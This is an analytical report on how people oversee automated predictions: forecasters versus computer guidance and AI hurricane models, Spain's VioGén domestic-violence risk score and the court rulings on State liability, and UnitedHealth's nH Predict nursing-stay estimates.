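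Some managers wanted to go further and have forecasters work only on the first few hours of the forecast, letting the guidance stand for the rest. Statistics at the time suggested that forecasters hardly improved on the guidance a day or more ahead and could use their time better elsewhere. Snellman supported automation but thought this plan would ruin them as forecasters. He argued that someone who takes over only in a critical situation is like an athlete who competes without practising. Bainbridge made a similar argument about process plants six years later.

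He also blamed managers, who usually criticised forecasters when they departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised them when they departed from it and were right. Albright explains the Kentucky bail decisions by the same incentive.

Snellman's remedy, starting in December 1975, was to score each office in his region against the guidance on its rain probabilities and send out a weekly ranking. The ranking used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. If it rains after a forecaster gave 70% and the guidance gave 50%, the forecaster scores 0.09 and the guidance 0.25. Comparing each office with its own guidance made the ranking fair to offices in places where rain is hard to predict.

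That winter, the region's forecasters issued their best rain forecasts yet, and their lead over the computer guidance widened after a period of shrinking. One winter with no comparison group is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which holding participants accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias.

Thirty years later, Stern (2007) pointed out in *The future role of humans in the weather forecasting process* that the feared decline had not happened and that forecasts had kept getting more accurate. This only partly answers the warning, because better guidance can improve official forecasts even if the people who pass them on contribute less each year.

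### What forecasters added when someone measured it

Novak and colleagues tried to measure what human forecasters add to the models. For rain, they used the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Over two decades, the centre's forecasters scored 20–40% higher than the two main US models when predicting at least an inch of rain in the coming day. Between 2008 and 2012, they scored 5–15% higher than the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. At its past rate of improvement, the US global model would have needed about 13 years to match the forecasters.

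The forecasters' advantage disappeared when they were compared with better automated forecasts. An automatic blend of several models, with its recurring errors removed, was ready an hour before the official forecast and did just as well in 2012, even for rainfall of three inches or more. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected version of the European Centre's ensemble (many runs of one model from slightly different starting points) beat the forecasters. A good statistical routine could therefore also deliver much of the forecasters' gain over a raw model.

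A Canadian trial reached a similar result with a simpler method. The storm prediction centre in Winnipeg automated its forecasts for days three to five in 2001, and its meteorologists complained that they could do better. The centre offered to score the forecasts of anyone who wanted to prove it, but nobody formally accepted for more than three years. In autumn 2004 Dave Carlsen, who had the best scores in the office that year, agreed to revise the forecasts for five cities over ten weeks. Purcell and Carlsen compared his edits with those of a deliberately crude routine that used no meteorology. For example, the routine never allowed a forecast of a fully sunny day, and it raised the daytime high whenever the high was less than nine degrees above the low.

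| Element | Forecaster's changes (share that helped) | Effect on error | Routine's changes (share that helped) | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 310 (82%) | −57% | 583 (78%) | −54% |
| Temperature | 102 (71%) | −6% | 156 (71%) | −18% |
| Rain and snow | 75 (36%) | +7% | 9 (under half) | +1% |
| Wind | 8 (38%) | slight rise | 0 | none |
| Overall | 495 (72%) | −4% | 748 (76%) | −9% |

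Nearly three-quarters of Carlsen's changes helped, but the crude routine cut the overall error by more than twice as much as he did. His edits made the forecasts of rain and snow worse, and the public cared most about those. The trial's timing favoured him, because the automated forecasts were at their worst in autumn. A trial of one person can't show what forecasters in general add, but Carlsen was a strong candidate, and he noted that a computer could easily take over his method.

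Forecasters seem to add most in unusual weather, where a statistical correction has few past cases to draw on. When those in Novak's study changed a temperature by 8°F (4.4°C) or more, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%, compared with about 5% for small changes. In Snellman's figures for airports in 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud came below 1,000 feet, while the guidance predicted 11%. However, both comparisons used older forms of guidance, and Novak and colleagues call for tests against the best automatic forecasts before anyone claims that humans are better at predicting unusual weather.

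*The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) reported a proposal to treat forecasters like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and intervene at critical moments.

### Selective intervention in Australia

From 2008, meteorologists at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology used map-editing software to adjust forecasts of wind, temperature and rain across their own region for the next seven days. Forecast rain or fog sometimes ended abruptly at a state border because different people had edited each side (Sturrock and Griffiths, *The changing role of operational meteorologists*, 2020). Management also doubted that the editing was worth the time, claiming that many meteorologists spent up to a third of their time on repetitive, "low-value" tasks (The New Daily, *Bureau of Meteorology hits out at ‘inaccurate’ reports of local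 forecasting changes*, 2018).

The bureau then compared its official forecasts with an automated first draft. *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) reports that the draft was generally as good and in many cases changed less from one issue to the next. By 2019, national procedures had made the draft the default from the third day onwards. Forecasters still use their own judgement for earlier days.

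For the later days, a forecaster rates how likely an event is and how much an edit would benefit the community. A matrix turns the two ratings into "no intervention", "intervention recommended" or "intervention required". An unlikely event six days away justifies an edit only if the edit would be extremely valuable, as with a possible tropical cyclone.

Sturrock and Griffiths describe a case from October 2019, during bushfires in New South Wales and Queensland. The models indicated 10–20 mm of rain over the fires a few days later. The figure was reasonable, and forecasters on the whole accepted the chance of rain, but they judged that it would come from thunderstorms. Some places might get almost none, while gusts could drive the fires and lightning could start new ones. The forecasters edited the thunderstorm forecast so that fire crews wouldn't rely on a soaking. They would have left the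 draft forecast alone if the same storms had threatened land without fires or drought.

For these later days, the machine's forecast goes out unless someone intervenes, so the staff now confirm forecasts rather than edit them. Those who intervene record their reasons, which helps the bureau improve the automation, but as in the bridge example, those who accept the machine's forecast don't have to explain why. Daily scoring partly makes up for this, because it also exposes errors in forecasts that nobody changed. Just and Foley found that some forecasters in Australia and the United States still felt "automated out of a job" and worried that blending models would smooth out extreme weather.

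### Machine-learned models and hurricanes

A newer kind of model learns patterns from decades of past weather and applies them to current conditions, often in minutes, instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. The European Centre began running one operationally in February 2025. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center followed that June and now uses models from Google DeepMind, the European Centre and the US National Weather Service. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the automatic blends that its forecasters consult.

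In early figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, reported by Jacobs (2025) in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, DeepMind's model had an average five-day error in storm position of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. Jacobs also reported that DeepMind's model had beaten the human forecasters. The National Hurricane Center's final report is more favourable to the forecasters. The agency's official track forecasts beat most models, though DeepMind's was slightly better at short range. Its official forecasts of storm strength had larger errors than the five-year average, in a season with many sudden intensifications, but they predicted those intensifications better than the models did.

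The forecasters had also become less dependent on the US model. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) explains that official errors normally rise and fall with that model's errors. In 2025 the model had its worst five-day track errors in 20 years, but the official forecast was still better than average, presumably because forecasters had shifted their trust to better guidance. Choosing which model to trust is a human contribution, even if the published track then stays close to that model's.

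Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center relied on DeepMind's model but didn't merely copy it when predicting Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly. For the first time, they predicted that a Category 1 storm would reach Category 5, the highest level. DeepMind's forecasts of the storm's track were comparable to the official forecast or slightly better, according to NOAA, the center's parent agency. But the center's director says in ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025) that the official forecast of the storm's strength beat every model at nearly every range.

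National Hurricane Center forecasters relied on DeepMind's model again for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, they matched their forecast closely to the model's from the start. Conventional models had first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, but it came ashore in the Florida Panhandle, as DeepMind's model had predicted. An outsider couldn't tell from the published track alone whether the forecasters had weighed the evidence or were just following the model.

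Forecasters also have less information for judging a forecast than before. The meteorologist Michael Lowry says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that nobody knows why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong. A forecaster can check the model's record and compare its output with observations, but can't trace how it produced the forecast. These comparisons cover only hurricanes over a season or two, so a good record doesn't establish that the models can predict a flash flood in one valley.

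Human forecasters still issue weather warnings. Specialists at the hurricane center make the final decision, and each advisory carries a forecaster's name. Local offices of the National Weather Service issue warnings of tornadoes and flash floods.

### Scores as a form of accountability

After each season, National Hurricane Center staff reconstruct every storm's path from all available data and measure how far each official forecast was from it. The center publishes the individual errors back to 1970. The Weather Prediction Center's score for forecasting an inch of rain goes to Congress under a 1993 law on government performance. If results get worse, people outside the forecast office can therefore ask why and look up how accurate the computer's forecasts were on the same days.

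Unlike Douer and Meyer's causal share, this comparison credits forecasters only for changes to the machine's forecast that reduce the error. But it doesn't measure how well they could forecast alone, because the official forecast already uses the machine's output.

Stern proposes that the computer average the forecaster's probability with its own, instead of the forecaster adjusting the computer's figure. In his example, the computer's 73% chance of rain and the forecaster's 47% give a forecast of 60%. Both figures stay on record and can be scored separately, which partly avoids the problem that Chiodo and colleagues raise about mixed contributions. The arrangement works less well when the forecaster receives important information at the last minute.

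Scoring a forecast well requires a clear definition of what it should predict. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, found that the automated wind forecasts at Australia's weather bureau predicted a typical wind on the hour, while its meteorologists were forecasting something closer to the peak within the hour. Each would have looked inaccurate by the other's standard. The bureau had left the definition unclear for years, and its forecasts improved after it defined the two quantities separately.

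Scores can also fail to reflect the errors that matter. Human and machine airport forecasts scored about the same under the official method in 1976, although the humans caught far more of the dangerous low cloud. Some scores reward caution. Suppose a forecaster has correctly predicted five storms and missed five, for a threat score of 5/10, or 50%. If she forecasts the next storm but puts it one county too far east, she adds both a miss and a false alarm, and her score falls to 5/12, or 42%. If she forecasts nothing, she adds only a miss, and her score falls to 5/11, or 45%. Yet the misplaced forecast may have been more useful to people nearby. In the Canadian trial, too, hedged forecasts usually had the lowest errors.

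Forecasts of disasters are the hardest to judge because disasters are rare. A forecaster may face only one catastrophic flood in her career, which is too few to show whether she handles them well. The Australian scoring system was designed for routine public forecasts and doesn't cover warnings.

### Why courts rarely award damages

People harmed by a bad forecast in the United States seldom win compensation in court. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims based on misrepresentation or on "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgement. In *Brown v. United States*, families of fishermen who died in a storm off New England in 1980 argued that the government had failed to repair a wind sensor on a weather buoy. They won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 1986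 because it considered maintaining the buoy a discretionary function.

Flood victims face a further obstacle because a 1928 law protects the government from liability for flood damage. In *National Manufacturing Co. v. United States* (1954), an appeals court relied on this law to reject claims that officials had wrongly reassured people before a flood in Kansas City. Federal forecasters are also personally protected, because the government normally replaces them as defendant when someone sues over negligence at work.

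The immunity has limits. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), an appeals court held the government liable after air traffic controllers failed to tell an approaching crew that visibility had worsened. Failing to report a known observation is easier to judge against a fixed duty than making a forecast that turns out wrong.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

The distinction between forecasting and passing on information also matters for the floods that struck central Texas on 4 July 2025 and killed more than 130 people, most of them in Kerr County. Some state and local officials said afterwards that the forecasts had not predicted so much rain.

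This complaint was correct about the prediction. The afternoon before, the local National Weather Service office forecast one to three inches of rain, with five to seven in isolated spots, and more than ten inches fell in places. Extreme rain was already known to be hard to forecast in the region. In *Extreme quantitative precipitation forecast performance at the weather prediction center*, Sukovich, Ralph and colleagues (2014) had found that national forecasts of extreme rain tended to be too low in the south and southwest.

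The forecasters' interpretation was better than the numbers in the forecast. They treated the situation as dangerous and issued a flood watch with it, then a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. and a flash flood emergency, the most urgent kind of alert, at 4:03 a.m. Critics can still ask whether the strongest wording should have come sooner.

Communication was weakest closest to the river. The warnings reached phones and radios while people slept, and mobile reception in the area was patchy. The county had discussed flood sirens for years without installing them. When a firefighter asked at 4:22 a.m. for the county's own phone alert, a dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. The weather office had extra forecasters on duty that night, but its post for coordinating warnings with local officials had been vacant since the spring, and people still dispute whether the vacancy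 made a difference.

The rainfall forecast for that day would score badly, but the 1:14 a.m. warning would count as a success because it was issued hours before the worst of the flood. An inquiry into who should have woken the people sleeping beside the river would need the county's emergency plan and call logs.

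## Spanish police and the VioGén risk score

Police in most of Spain have used risk scores from VioGén since 2007, when the Interior Ministry launched the system to monitor violence against women by current or former partners. Catalonia and the Basque Country have separate systems. VioGén predicts whether the same man will attack the same woman again. Its score can change the event it predicts, because a woman with a high score gets protection that may prevent an attack.

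### From the police station to a protection plan

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and answers questions about the case. According to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025), the 35 questions cover matters such as the intensity of the abuse, the man's access to weapons, and whether the woman has left him or is thinking of leaving. The officer isn't supposed to read the questions out. Molina Sánchez explains in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* (2026) that the officer should draw the information from the woman's own account, look for other evidence such as witnesses, medical reports and criminal records, and only then fill in the form.

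The software adds up the answers, giving more weight to factors that studies have linked to repeated violence, and returns a risk class. The ministry has published the factors but not their weights. Each class has its own police measures, which officers must apply. The table shows the five classes in use before 2025, with the review deadlines from a 2019 instruction.

| Risk class | Next police review | Typical protection |
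|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Within 90 days | Information on rights, safety advice, emergency numbers |
| Low | Within 60 days | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Medium | Within 30 days | Follow-up by a named officer |
| High | Within 7 days | Patrols near the home, sometimes an escort |
| Extreme | Within 72 hours | Round-the-clock police protection |

The officer also sends the score to the prosecutor and the judge. If the woman has asked for a protection order, the judge decides whether there is evidence of a crime and an objective risk to her, and isn't bound by the score. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023) point out in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* that the score is therefore one piece of evidence in court, but practically determines how much protection the police will give.

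### A score that officers can only raise

An officer can raise the risk class, with a short written explanation, but can't lower it, so the software sets a minimum. This rule protects women from an officer who doubts their story. It also means that an officer who left a low score in place can't claim to have had no power to raise it.

Officers seldom use this power. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024 for an investigation that appears in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. Workload may be part of the reason. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible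 for more than 100 victims. Unlike accepting a score, raising one requires an explanation and commits scarce patrols.

García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez conclude that VioGén works in practice as a fully automated system. That describes the last step well, when officers decide whether to accept the score, but not the first, when they enter the data. As the experiments on machine advice showed, an acceptance rate can't measure how much officers contribute to the outcome. In VioGén, they have to judge whether a man's jealousy is "exaggerated" or whether sex was consensual. An officer who takes a woman's account lightly can lower her score through the answers entered, and the ban on lowering the calculated score doesn't prevent this.

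In January 2025, the government announced an overhaul called VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer put a woman in the lowest risk class, that police must enter more information about her, and that some women will receive personalised protection plans. Police still seem to be allowed to adjust the software's rating only upward. Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025), a survey of technology in criminal justice, describes this rule, but it lists the questions from an older form and notes that the ministry had released no further technical details of the new system by August 2025.

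### Rare killings and a large low-risk group

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry wouldn't disclose their scores. The New York Times instead examined reports by a Spanish judicial agency, mostly covering 2010 to 2022, which gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. Of these, 55 had a negligible or low score. (Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, gives the figure as 55 of 247, which wrongly treats all the unknown scores as higher ones.)

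Most women who report violence have low scores, so the fact that 56% of the victims did too does not by itself show that the system predicts poorly. In 2024, the system classed 83% of its 92,000 active cases as little risk. Killings are also very rare. The ministry says about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment.

Suppose that 100,000 women report violence and that their partners later kill 30 of them. If the software puts 83,000 women in the two lowest classes and 56% of the deaths occur there, the result looks like this:

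| Group | Women | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low risk | 83,000 | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Medium risk or above | 17,000 | 13 | 1 in 1,300 |

Most of the deaths are in the low-risk group, but a woman in the higher-risk group is nearly four times as likely to die. Choosing 17,000 women at random would include about five of the 30 future victims, while the software's selection includes 13. To do better, officers working without the software would have to find more than 13 when choosing the same number of women. The count of 55 in 98 doesn't measure how many they would find, so it can't show whether the tool is better or worse than they are.

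The example is rough because it combines a snapshot of cases from 2024 with deaths from earlier years. The true difference between the groups may be larger, since protection probably saved some women with high scores. The ministry also says that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. But the 17 women in the low-risk group would have had little more than phone calls. Even when a tool ranks women better than chance, some who need protection may not get it.

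Formal validation studies have mainly measured how well VioGén predicts new violence of any kind, which is what it was designed to do. A 2017 study by the psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create the system, and his team reported an area under the curve of between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who suffered another attack had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the Basque Country's tool identified only 48% of the severe cases in its original validation on 450 police files, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

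Later outcomes were consistent with the risk ranking. According to the ministry, 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score reported further harm. The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007. Police practice, the law and public attitudes were also changing during that time, so the decline can't all be attributed to the software.

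All these figures come from the ministry or people close to it. In 2018, the ministry didn't take up an offer of a free, confidential audit from Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology. Eticas then examined the system from outside, using interviews and public records. López Ossorio dismissed the result because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data, which the ministry controls. He told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women in the system.

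### Two women whom judges refused to protect

In September 2016, 26-year-old Stefany González Escarramán went to the Guardia Civil, which polices much of rural Spain, in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville. Her husband had punched her in the face, choked her, and thrown objects that hit their three-year-old child. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén scored her risk as negligible. She appeared in court the next day with a swollen black eye, and the judge refused a protection order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. The rules at the time set no deadline for reassessing a negligible-risk case without a court order. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

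Each party could point to another's part in the decision. The officers could say that the software had calculated the score and that the judge made the final decision on the order. The judge could say that the police, who had investigated the case, had found no appreciable risk. The ministry could say that its software is only advisory. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020*, from the ministry's Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, describes the assessment as an estimate of probability meant to help the professional decide.

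Lina, a mother in Benalmádena on the south coast, reported her former partner in January 2025. He had been threatening her, and that day he had allegedly raised his hand as if to hit her. VioGén scored her risk as medium, and a court in Málaga refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, on 9 February, she died in a fire at her home. Her former partner had allegedly let himself in with his own key. He was among those who escaped the fire, and police arrested him.

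In her case, the police could say that they had followed procedure, since a medium score allowed them 30 days to contact her again. A high score would have required contact within a week. Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga but wasn't in charge of the case, accepted that something had gone wrong with the assessment. But she told the BBC that it hadn't triggered the killing and that only the killer was guilty.

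The court authorities didn't let the BBC interview the judge in Lina's case, so it isn't known how far the score influenced the judge. Another judge in the same city, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, said she treats VioGén as one element among many. She sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low scores and sometimes finds no danger where the score is medium or high. A judge can therefore depart from the score in both directions, unlike a police officer. The criminologist Juanjo Medina says nobody has systematically studied how the score affects courts or police.

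A low score can also discourage people who have no official duty to use it. VioGén scored Lobna Hemid as low risk in January 2022. She obtained a restraining order, but her family and friends say her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her court-appointed lawyer for help, he heard that the police wouldn't act because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after her report.

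### What the Audiencia Nacional decided in 2020

González Escarramán's family claimed compensation from the State. The Spanish constitution gives people a right to compensation for harm that public services cause, and a 2015 law extends this right to cases where the service functioned normally. Claimants don't have to prove that an official was at fault, but they must show that the service caused harm they had no legal duty to bear.

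The government's advisory body, the Council of State, recommended rejecting the claim. Its majority held that the police assessment was only preparation for a judge's decision and so couldn't have caused the death. It suggested that the family might instead claim for judicial error.

The Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears claims against the central government, disagreed on 30 September 2020. It accepted that the officers had completed the formal steps, but found the State liable because their assessment of the risk was inadequate and had left the victim with minimal police protection. The court did not base liability on the judge's refusal, because a claim for judicial error needs a separate procedure that first declares the error, and nobody had appealed against the refusal. Magro Servet (2021) quotes the ruling at length in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control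 de la valoración*.

To explain why, the court adopted a dissenting opinion from the Council of State. The dissent listed evidence that the officers had or could have obtained:

- A medical report confirmed the woman's injuries, while her husband, who claimed that she had attacked him, had none.
- She had earlier reported him for threatening her with a knife, though she later withdrew the complaint.
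- She said that he had forced her to have sex.
- She told staff at a municipal equality office that he had once tried to kill his first wife with his service weapon in the Dominican Republic, where he had been a police officer. A treaty allowed Spain to request his criminal record.
- On 22 September, he walked uninvited into that office while she was being interviewed, and the staff saw her terror. The office was in contact with the Guardia Civil six days before her death, but the officers didn't revise the score.

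The dissent argued that a proper inquiry would have produced a high or extreme score, and that the killing alone proved the assessment wrong. The second argument is weak, because a correct estimate of a small risk will sometimes precede a death. The evidence available before the killing makes a much stronger case against the officers.

The court admitted that nobody could know whether a higher score would have saved her, but considered it enough that police protection could have prevented the death. The Interior Ministry had to pay €180,000, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family after Guardia Civil failed* (2020). This compensated for the failure to protect her and was separate from anything the killer owed.

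The court didn't find a fault in the formula. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez argue that no outsider could tell whether the software was also at fault, because its weights are secret. This made no difference to the family's claim, since the ministry is liable for both the tool and the officers who use it. Under state liability, a court doesn't have to divide the blame between them, but a family can win without anyone finding out whether the formula needs correcting.

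### Other claims against the State

Before VioGén existed, Ángela González Carreño repeatedly asked for protection from her former partner, who then killed their daughter. A United Nations committee found in 2014 that Spain had violated her rights, but the Audiencia Nacional dismissed her claim for compensation in 2016. She won on appeal when the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1263/2018* (2018) gave effect to the committee's recommendation. The González Escarramán ruling was the first in which a Spanish court recognised a failure to protect without outside prompting, and García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez knew of no other in 2023.

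The State has also accepted liability without a court judgment. In February 2018, Itziar Prats reported threats from her husband and gave recordings of some of them to the police. VioGén scored the case as low risk, and a judge, relying partly on the score, refused to stop him seeing their two daughters. He killed both girls that September. In opinion 661/2021, the Council of State found a chain of errors involving the algorithm, the officers who collected the data, and the lawyers and judges. It stressed that police had used an outdated version of VioGén. The government acknowledged failures by the Interior and Justice ministries and agreed to pay compensation.

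### The duty to protect and the unforeseeable crime

The broader argument for State liability comes from human rights law. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a State violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and didn't do what they reasonably could to prevent it. Because the test includes what authorities ought to have known, a wrongly low score doesn't excuse the State if officers reached it by failing to question witnesses or check records.

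Later rulings made the test easier to meet in domestic violence cases. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the court said that a claimant need only prove that protection could have changed the outcome or reduced the harm. In *Talpis v. Italy* (2017), it said that authorities must judge the immediacy of a threat in the context of repeated violence within a family. One of its judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, went further and argued that a present but not yet imminent risk should be enough, because otherwise the State would always act too late.

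The counterargument is that the State isn't liable for every crime it fails to prevent. The United Kingdom won in *Osman* because the court thought the authorities couldn't have foreseen the killing from the teacher's earlier behaviour. Spanish law likewise releases the State from liability when a third party's act is decisive enough to break the causal link between the public service and the harm. The ministry's observation that homicide is too rare to predict accurately supports this argument. If only one in several thousand women with a low score will be killed, one such death doesn't show that anyone assessed the victim carelessly.

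This is a good defence when officers investigated thoroughly and found no serious warning signs. It fails when such signs were already in the file, as in González Escarramán's case. It is hardest to judge when officers entered everything correctly but the formula gave the facts too little weight. The State chose the formula and has the records to test it, so it could have known about a systematic error, but a bereaved family can't prove one without seeing the weights.

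It is also difficult to prove that better protection would have prevented an attack. Molina Sánchez proposes compensating victims for a lost chance of safety when the usual standard of proof cannot be met. The State would pay nothing if proper action had less than a 10% chance of preventing the harm, the full amount above 75%, and a proportional share in between. If the full loss were €180,000 and protection had a 40% chance of preventing it, the family would receive €72,000. She would calculate the chance partly from VioGén's data. But the score estimates how likely an attack is, not how much a patrol or an escort reduces that likelihood. Estimating the reduction would require comparing women at similar risk who received different protection.

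### Reforms and the remaining criticism

Designers had already changed VioGén in 2019, after research showed that the factors associated with killings differ from those associated with less serious violence. Since then, the software has also calculated the risk of a lethal attack and automatically raised the risk class when that risk is high. López Ossorio told Catanzaro that the number of extreme scores rose and the number of high ones almost doubled. The reform thus shifted some of the upward corrections from officers to the software.

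The 2025 overhaul hasn't satisfied the critics. Sanz Gallardo argues that a supposedly advisory score becomes binding in practice, because officers see it before any other assessment and police measures are already attached to it. She adds that judges can't decide independently when the information they receive has passed through a system they can't examine. This second argument is less convincing when a judge hears the woman and reads the medical report, but it is strong when the judge has little more than the police file. Victims' groups want psychologists or other specialists to lead the interviews, because frightened women often leave out the worst facts. The judge Victoria Rosell wants VioGén to use health and education records as well.

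Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the New York Times that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame human monitoring when it fails. She suggests having people state their own decision before they see the machine's. If officers recorded a risk class before VioGén displayed one, investigators could later check whether the officers had judged the case themselves, and researchers could finally compare the software with unaided officers on the same cases.

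## Health insurers and the nH Predict length-of-stay estimate

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The company naviHealth, now part of UnitedHealth Group, runs it for patients in Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers that provide its benefits in return for a fixed government payment per member. An insurer that pays for fewer days of care keeps more of that payment, so it can gain from an estimate that is too low. A low VioGén score saves police work, but nobody profits from it.

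### What the program estimates

The program compares details such as a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with records of earlier patients. The database covers about six million people, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary critical of the insurers. The resulting report estimates the patient's length of stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a planning tool that lets staff arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

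Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only in such a facility. nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay from when similar patients left, so someone still has to examine whether this patient needs daily skilled care today.

An estimate can be correct on average for a group and still be wrong for every patient in it. Suppose that out of 100 similar patients, 50 needed 10 days of care and the other 50 needed 24. The average is 17 days, which is a week too long for half the patients and a week too short for the rest. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, the first half have already gone home and the other half lose a week of care that they need.

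The estimate can also bring about the outcome it predicts. If the estimate is 17 days, the insurer stops paying on day 17, and the patient leaves because she can't afford to stay, her file records a 17-day stay and the prediction looks accurate. If naviHealth added such files to its database, later estimates would partly reflect insurers' decisions to stop paying. A fair test of the estimate's accuracy would need an independent judgement of when each patient was ready to leave.

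### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

In March 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin who was recovering in a nursing facility in 2019 from a shattered shoulder. An allergy limited the pain medicine she could take. nH Predict estimated that she would stay 16.6 days. After a reviewer looked at her case, a medical director cited the estimate to support ending her coverage, and her insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day. The insurer considered her ready to return to the apartment where she lived alone, but notes from the facility recorded severe pain and showed that she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

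The insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, which didn't buy naviHealth until May 2020. In this report's terms, naviHealth was the provider of the prediction and Security was the deployer.

More than a year later, a federal judge who heard her appeal found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care and called its decision "at best, speculative". By then she had spent her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

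The medical director could reasonably mention the estimate, since a doctor may want to know how long similar patients stayed. The problem was that the evidence about Walter herself contradicted it. Her appeal held the insurer accountable only by making it pay for her stay. A judge in such an appeal doesn't examine how the insurer treats other patients, or what its managers and suppliers tell staff to do with the estimates.

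### Targets that reward agreement

In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. The company later tightened the target to 1% for 2023. For an estimate of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four hours, and nobody can judge an elderly patient's recovery that precisely.

If the target applied to the average of a caseload, staff had somewhat more freedom. A case manager with 20 patients, each projected to stay 17 days, could exceed the combined 340 days by 3.4 days. One patient who needed ten extra days would use nearly three times that allowance unless others went home early. The manager could still make exceptions, but each one would add pressure to shorten the other patients' stays.

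Under either reading, the target measures agreement with the prediction. Snellman's ranking rewarded forecasters who correctly departed from the computer, whereas a naviHealth employee who correctly kept a patient for ten more days would score worse. People who are held accountable for conformity rather than accuracy have a reason to follow the machine even when they know it is wrong.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), filed by patients who are suing UnitedHealth, alleges that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from the program's recommendations. UnitedHealth denies their account of how it uses nH Predict. A target also doesn't prove that any particular refusal was wrong. A manager could defend a looser target as a way to notice and ask about unusually long stays. This defence is weak for a 1% target, because almost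 every patient whose recovery differed from the estimate would count as unusual.

### What the company says its staff do

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and that only physicians deny coverage, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient. Two naviHealth managers supported this in sworn declarations in February 2026 and described the following division of work for skilled nursing facilities.

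| Staff | Number | Power over coverage | Use of nH Predict, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-authorisation reviewers (nurses and therapists) | About 460 | Approve a stay before it begins, or refer the request to a doctor | None since May 2023 |
| Care coordinators (nurses and therapists) | About 1,500 | Approve more days, or refer the case to a doctor | Planning the discharge and helping to set review dates |
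| Medical directors (physicians) | About 122 | Approve or refuse | None when refusing |

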